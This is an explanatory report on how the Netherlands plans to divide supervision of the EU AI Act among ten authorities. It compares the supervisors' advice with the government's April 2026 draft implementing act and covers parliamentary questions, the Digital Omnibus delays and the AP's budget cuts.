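The final advice left several matters for later:

- the handling of incident reports and the reporting duties under the Act;
- the practical organisation of the secretariat;
- the capacity and expertise needed to supervise Annex I products;
- the mismatch between the EU's definitions of critical infrastructure.

AP and RDI asked the ministers to prioritise designating supervisors, particularly for the prohibitions, and creating the legal bases for cooperation and information sharing.

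The supervisors' condition on staff and money applied to the whole structure. If the minister adopted all or part of the division of tasks, the parties would have to agree on resources before the supervisors accepted the work. Each supervisor involved would assess, as usual, whether it could implement and enforce the new rules.

The money would have to come from several ministries, and the supervisors warned that this could leave part of the work unfunded. The risk is greatest for sectoral supervisors, because a ministry could easily overlook extra work that comes without new powers. The education inspectorate, for example, would need staff to report problems, take part in sandbox projects and advise the AP on the consequences of a recall. If the inspectorate had too few staff, the AP might have to decide on a recall without knowing much about how it would affect schools. The supervisors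 also wanted money for training and for secondments between their organisations.

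## What did the government adopt, and what did others say?

On 20 April 2026, more than 17 months after the final advice, State Secretary of Economic Affairs Aerdts wrote to the lower house that the government had largely adopted it. Alongside the letter, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat released a draft implementing act, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, and gave the public six weeks to comment. The government kept the proposed division of tasks almost unchanged and departed from the advice mainly on the courts, the AP's internal organisation and some powers that the supervisors had wanted for the RDI.

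### From the advice to the draft act

The government published its list of fundamental rights authorities in the autumn of 2024. Designating the market surveillance authorities took much longer. The government missed the EU deadline of 2 August 2025, and on 29 September it promised to inform parliament once it had decided. Aerdts later explained that the government wanted to design the supervision carefully and had accepted that the act would probably take effect later than the EU rules require.

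The supervisors had asked for a different approach. In their final advice, *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (RDI, 2024), they wrote that the AI Act's deadlines were fixed, so each supervisor had to prepare while the ministries drafted the law, and needed money to do so.

The ministry's digital economy department (Directie Digitale Economie) said in a note to the ministry's leadership that laws implementing EU rules do not require a public consultation, but it favoured holding one because AI attracts so much public attention. While the consultation ran, each intended market surveillance authority had to assess whether it could carry out and enforce the act. The AP, the advisory board on regulatory burden and the Council for the Judiciary also had to review it.

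### How the proposal compares with the advice

| Subject | Supervisors' advice | Government proposal, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authorities | Eight | Ten |
| AI in products | Five existing product authorities | The same |
| Most Annex III uses | AP | AP |
| The courts' own AI systems | AP, with a reservation | Two judicial authorities |
| Products that cross domains | RDI, with its own legal power | No such power in the chapters on designation and coordination |
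| Designating conformity assessment bodies | Existing authorities; RDI for the rest, including combined applications | Existing authorities; Minister of Economic Affairs (RDI) for biometrics |
| Cooperation agreement | One agreement that includes sectoral supervisors | Compulsory for market surveillance and notifying authorities, voluntary for sectoral supervisors |
| Secretariat for the European AI Board | Run by AP and RDI, with a legal basis | No provision on coordination mentions it |
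| AI supervision within the AP | Separately recognisable | Separate by law, with a veto for one board member |

Aerdts gave much the same reasons for the division as the supervisors, and kept the AI Act's default supervisors for products and financial institutions.

For products, the draft mostly adds the new powers to existing Dutch laws. For example, the Commodities Act (Warenwet) would cover AI in toys, lifts and machinery, and the Telecommunications Act would cover AI in radio equipment. In several places the draft gives the formal power to a minister where the letter names an inspectorate. For critical infrastructure, it gives the power to the ministers the RDI and the ILT work for.

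The supervisors had not worked out how to protect judicial independence when the courts' AI systems are supervised. The government proposes that the procurator general at the Supreme Court oversee the systems of most courts, and that the president of the Council of State's administrative law division oversee that division's systems. These two officials raise the number of authorities from eight to ten. Under the draft act, neither could impose fines or orders. Both are also on the government's list of fundamental rights authorities, so they would have the same double role as the AP. The draft requires the AP to separate its AI tasks from its other work, but has no such rule for the two officials.

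The draft also appears to leave unclear which authority would supervise a company that sells dispute-resolution AI to arbitrators. The AI Act's category for the administration of justice includes AI used in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, but the draft assigns supervision only for the courts' own systems in this category. The AP receives only the neighbouring category of democratic processes.

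The letter and the draft give DNB different roles in financial supervision. In the letter, the AFM is the only financial supervisor with a role in supervising the prohibited practices, and both the AFM and DNB supervise the transparency duties of financial institutions. The draft lists DNB under the prohibited practices and omits it from the transparency duties. Swapping the two entries would make the draft match the letter, which suggests a drafting error.

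The planned ministerial regulation could not fix this, because it can only limit an authority to certain categories of operators, not add an authority that the act leaves out. It also offers no clear way to restrict the AFM to the bans on manipulation and exploitation, since these bans concern types of conduct rather than types of company. The banks and the AFM both criticised the draft's division of roles, and the text does need work on this point.

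The RDI would become the central contact point that every member state must have for the Commission and for anyone with questions about supervision. However, it would not get the broader role that the supervisors had proposed for products that cross domains. The NVWA, the RDI and the AP would each supervise their own part of the talking doll with a Wi-Fi connection, and none of them could take charge of the whole case. If AI in a professional machine made food unsafe, the NLA and the NVWA would have to agree on their roles themselves, for instance in the cooperation protocol.

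Aerdts's letter also does not mention the RDI's "broom function" for conformity assessment bodies. An organisation that wants to test AI in both lifts and medical devices could therefore have to apply to two ministers, which the supervisors had tried to avoid.

**The AP.** The government wants a stricter separation within the AP than the AP had planned in May 2024. The draft implementing act would require the AP to put one board member other than the chair in charge of its tasks under the act. A decision on those tasks would count only if this member had voted for it. The member could block a decision but not take one alone. The staff who work on AI supervision would also be separate from other staff, except for general support services.

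The separation matters most when a system breaks two laws at once, such as recruitment software that discriminates and also processes applicants' data unlawfully. If the board member for AI refused to support a recall, the AP could still act under data protection law but could not take the software off the market under the AI Act. Aerdts did not explain why the AP's own plan was insufficient. The Christian democratic party CDA asked how the separation would work in practice.

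The rule also limits the role of the AP's new chair, Geert Potjewijd. Under the draft, he could vote on AI cases but could not be the board member responsible for them. *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026) reports that he previously worked as a lawyer for Meta, TikTok, Uber and Booking.com. Critics of his appointment, including the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, argued that this work damages the credibility an AP chair needs, while others considered the experience an advantage.

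The draft also sets out the authorities' enforcement powers. Their investigators could obtain an AI system under a false identity. They could also enter a home without the resident's consent if an examining magistrate gave permission. If nothing else would remove a serious risk, an authority could order someone to take online content down, restrict access to a website or app, or display a warning. This order would also require a magistrate's permission and could not lead to the blocking or filtering of internet traffic.

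The draft would let authorities impose fines up to the maximums in the AI Act, but it provides no fine for breaching the Article 4 duty on AI literacy, which means that staff who work with AI should know enough about it. The AP, the AFM and DNB would supervise this duty and could order an organisation to comply.

### Parliament's questions about fragmentation

Five parties responded to the letter with written questions, which the Tweede Kamer published. The liberal-conservative VVD raised the most basic objection, that Aerdts had described the division of supervision among ten authorities without justifying it. The objection is partly fair, because the letter's two main points mostly list who would supervise what.

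But the number of supervisors follows mostly from the AI Act itself. Seven of the ten are the existing product and financial supervisors, which are the Act's default choice. Two are judicial authorities, included to protect judicial independence, and the only other one is the AP. To concentrate supervision further, the government would have had to justify replacing supervisors that already knew their sectors. A lift or a bank would also have had one supervisor for its AI and another for everything else.

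The social-liberal D66, the CDA and the right-wing JA21 accepted or understood the use of existing expertise, but worried that authorities might interpret the same rules differently. D66 asked whether the AP and the RDI could draw up joint enforcement frameworks, guidelines on interpretation or supervisory agendas. The draft allows for this in the compulsory protocol. The AP and the RDI may also build up expertise and infrastructure for the other authorities to use.

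JA21 asked how the AP and the RDI could enforce coordination. The draft contains little on this beyond agreements between the authorities. The left-wing party PRO feared that supervisors would hesitate to act where their fields meet. The RDI's power over cross-domain products would have reduced that risk for products.

The CDA asked how companies, citizens and institutions would know which supervisor to approach. The RDI's role as contact point helps, but it would supervise few of the Annex III uses itself. For example, a parent with a question about school software could start at the RDI, but would then probably need the AP or the education inspectorate.

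PRO also asked where exactly the government had departed from the advice, why, and whether the supervisors could accept the result. Aerdts's letter does not list the differences. The reason for departing from the advice on the courts is clear enough, but the letter does not explain the missing RDI powers or the position of sectoral supervisors. The supervisors' advice on both points was meant to address the fragmentation that several parties feared.

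The VVD asked where the regulatory sandbox's physical test site would be, how one sandbox could serve very different sectors, and whether the whole country could become a sandbox. Under the government's plan, supervisors would give developers legal and technical advice in a single sandbox for all sectors, but would not supply data or technical infrastructure. They could be flexible but could not suspend any rules, so turning the whole country into a sandbox would not exempt companies from the AI Act. JA21 asked which safeguards would protect fundamental rights and safety during experiments.

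### Rules without a Dutch supervisor

The intended authorities receive formal powers under the AI Act only when the implementing act takes effect. Companies must comply regardless, because an EU regulation applies directly in every member state. JA21 asked what supervisors could do in the meantime, and the VVD asked whether the Commission might start infringement proceedings against the Netherlands.

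Supervisors can still use their existing powers. The ACM can act against algorithms that mislead consumers, the RDI can examine algorithms that affect the stability of telecom networks, and the AP can intervene when an algorithm processes personal data unlawfully. These powers cover some of the conduct that the AI Act regulates, but they do not allow the AP to demand the technical documentation the Act requires or to have a system withdrawn from the market for breaching it.

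PRO cited the scraping of facial images as a prohibited practice that continues, and referred to press reports about Meta's use of photos and posts. The example is weaker than it seems, because the ban concerns facial recognition databases, not the training of a general AI model on users' photos. A complaint about such training would fit better under data protection law, with or without an implementing act.

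The Dutch delay now matters less because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, which gives the Netherlands more time to appoint supervisors for those systems. The postponement is part of the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and intended to make compliance easier for companies. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the amendments entered into force on 27 July.

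The AI Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025. *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026 and that the Commission began its own enforcement that day. The AP cannot yet enforce these duties under the AI Act, for instance against the provider of a municipal chatbot.

The Omnibus also added a ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make nude images of people. The European Commission announced the start of the ban in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The Dutch draft assigns the chapter on prohibited practices as a whole, so the AP could take on this ban without a change to its list of tasks. Aerdts had written in April that the government would add changes from the Omnibus to the bill where necessary and possible.

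### Money and the state of the bill

The April 2026 letter contained no budget for the new supervision. The intended authorities were still calculating the cost, and Aerdts left open whether they would receive extra money, as the supervisors had wanted, or have to shift funds from other work.

PRO called it unrealistic to expect no extra supervision costs. D66 asked whether the government agreed that existing supervision should not suffer. The CDA warned of legal tasks that supervisors lack the money or specialists to carry out, and JA21 pointed out that AI experts are scarce.

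The government's budget of September 2026 increased these concerns. Monterie reported that the AP will receive €56.8 million in 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026. The cut for 2027 is €3.8 million smaller than the government had planned a year earlier, but larger cuts follow from 2028. By 2030 the AP's budget falls to €49.4 million, about half the €100 million the AP says it needs.

These amounts cover all the AP's work, so they do not show what AI supervision would cost, but they show that the AP has little room to pay for it from existing funds, especially since it already struggles to handle privacy complaints on time. Sandra Molenaar, director of the consumer organisation Consumentenbond, called the cuts incomprehensible and said the rise of AI requires a stronger supervisor.

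The draft act would add one source of income by letting market surveillance authorities charge companies for costs connected with using their powers, at rates the minister would set. Sectoral supervisors could not use this provision and would still depend on their ministries for money.

On 17 November 2026, members of parliament El Boujdaini, Kathmann and Zwinkels submitted a motion on the funding (El Boujdaini and Kathmann, 2026, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s*). They noted that the AI Act obliges member states to give supervisors sufficient resources, and that the government had not yet reserved any money for this from 2028. They asked the government to establish what the supervision requires and to inform the lower house before the spring budget update of 2027.

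According to Aerdts's letter, the bill can go to the lower house only after the Council of State has given its advice and the government has found all the money for it. The ministry had planned to submit a revised bill to the cabinet around the summer of 2026, and then to the Council of State. In mid-November 2026, the bill did not meet the funding condition because no money was reserved from 2028 onwards. Both houses would still have to approve the bill before the AP could enforce the prohibitions.
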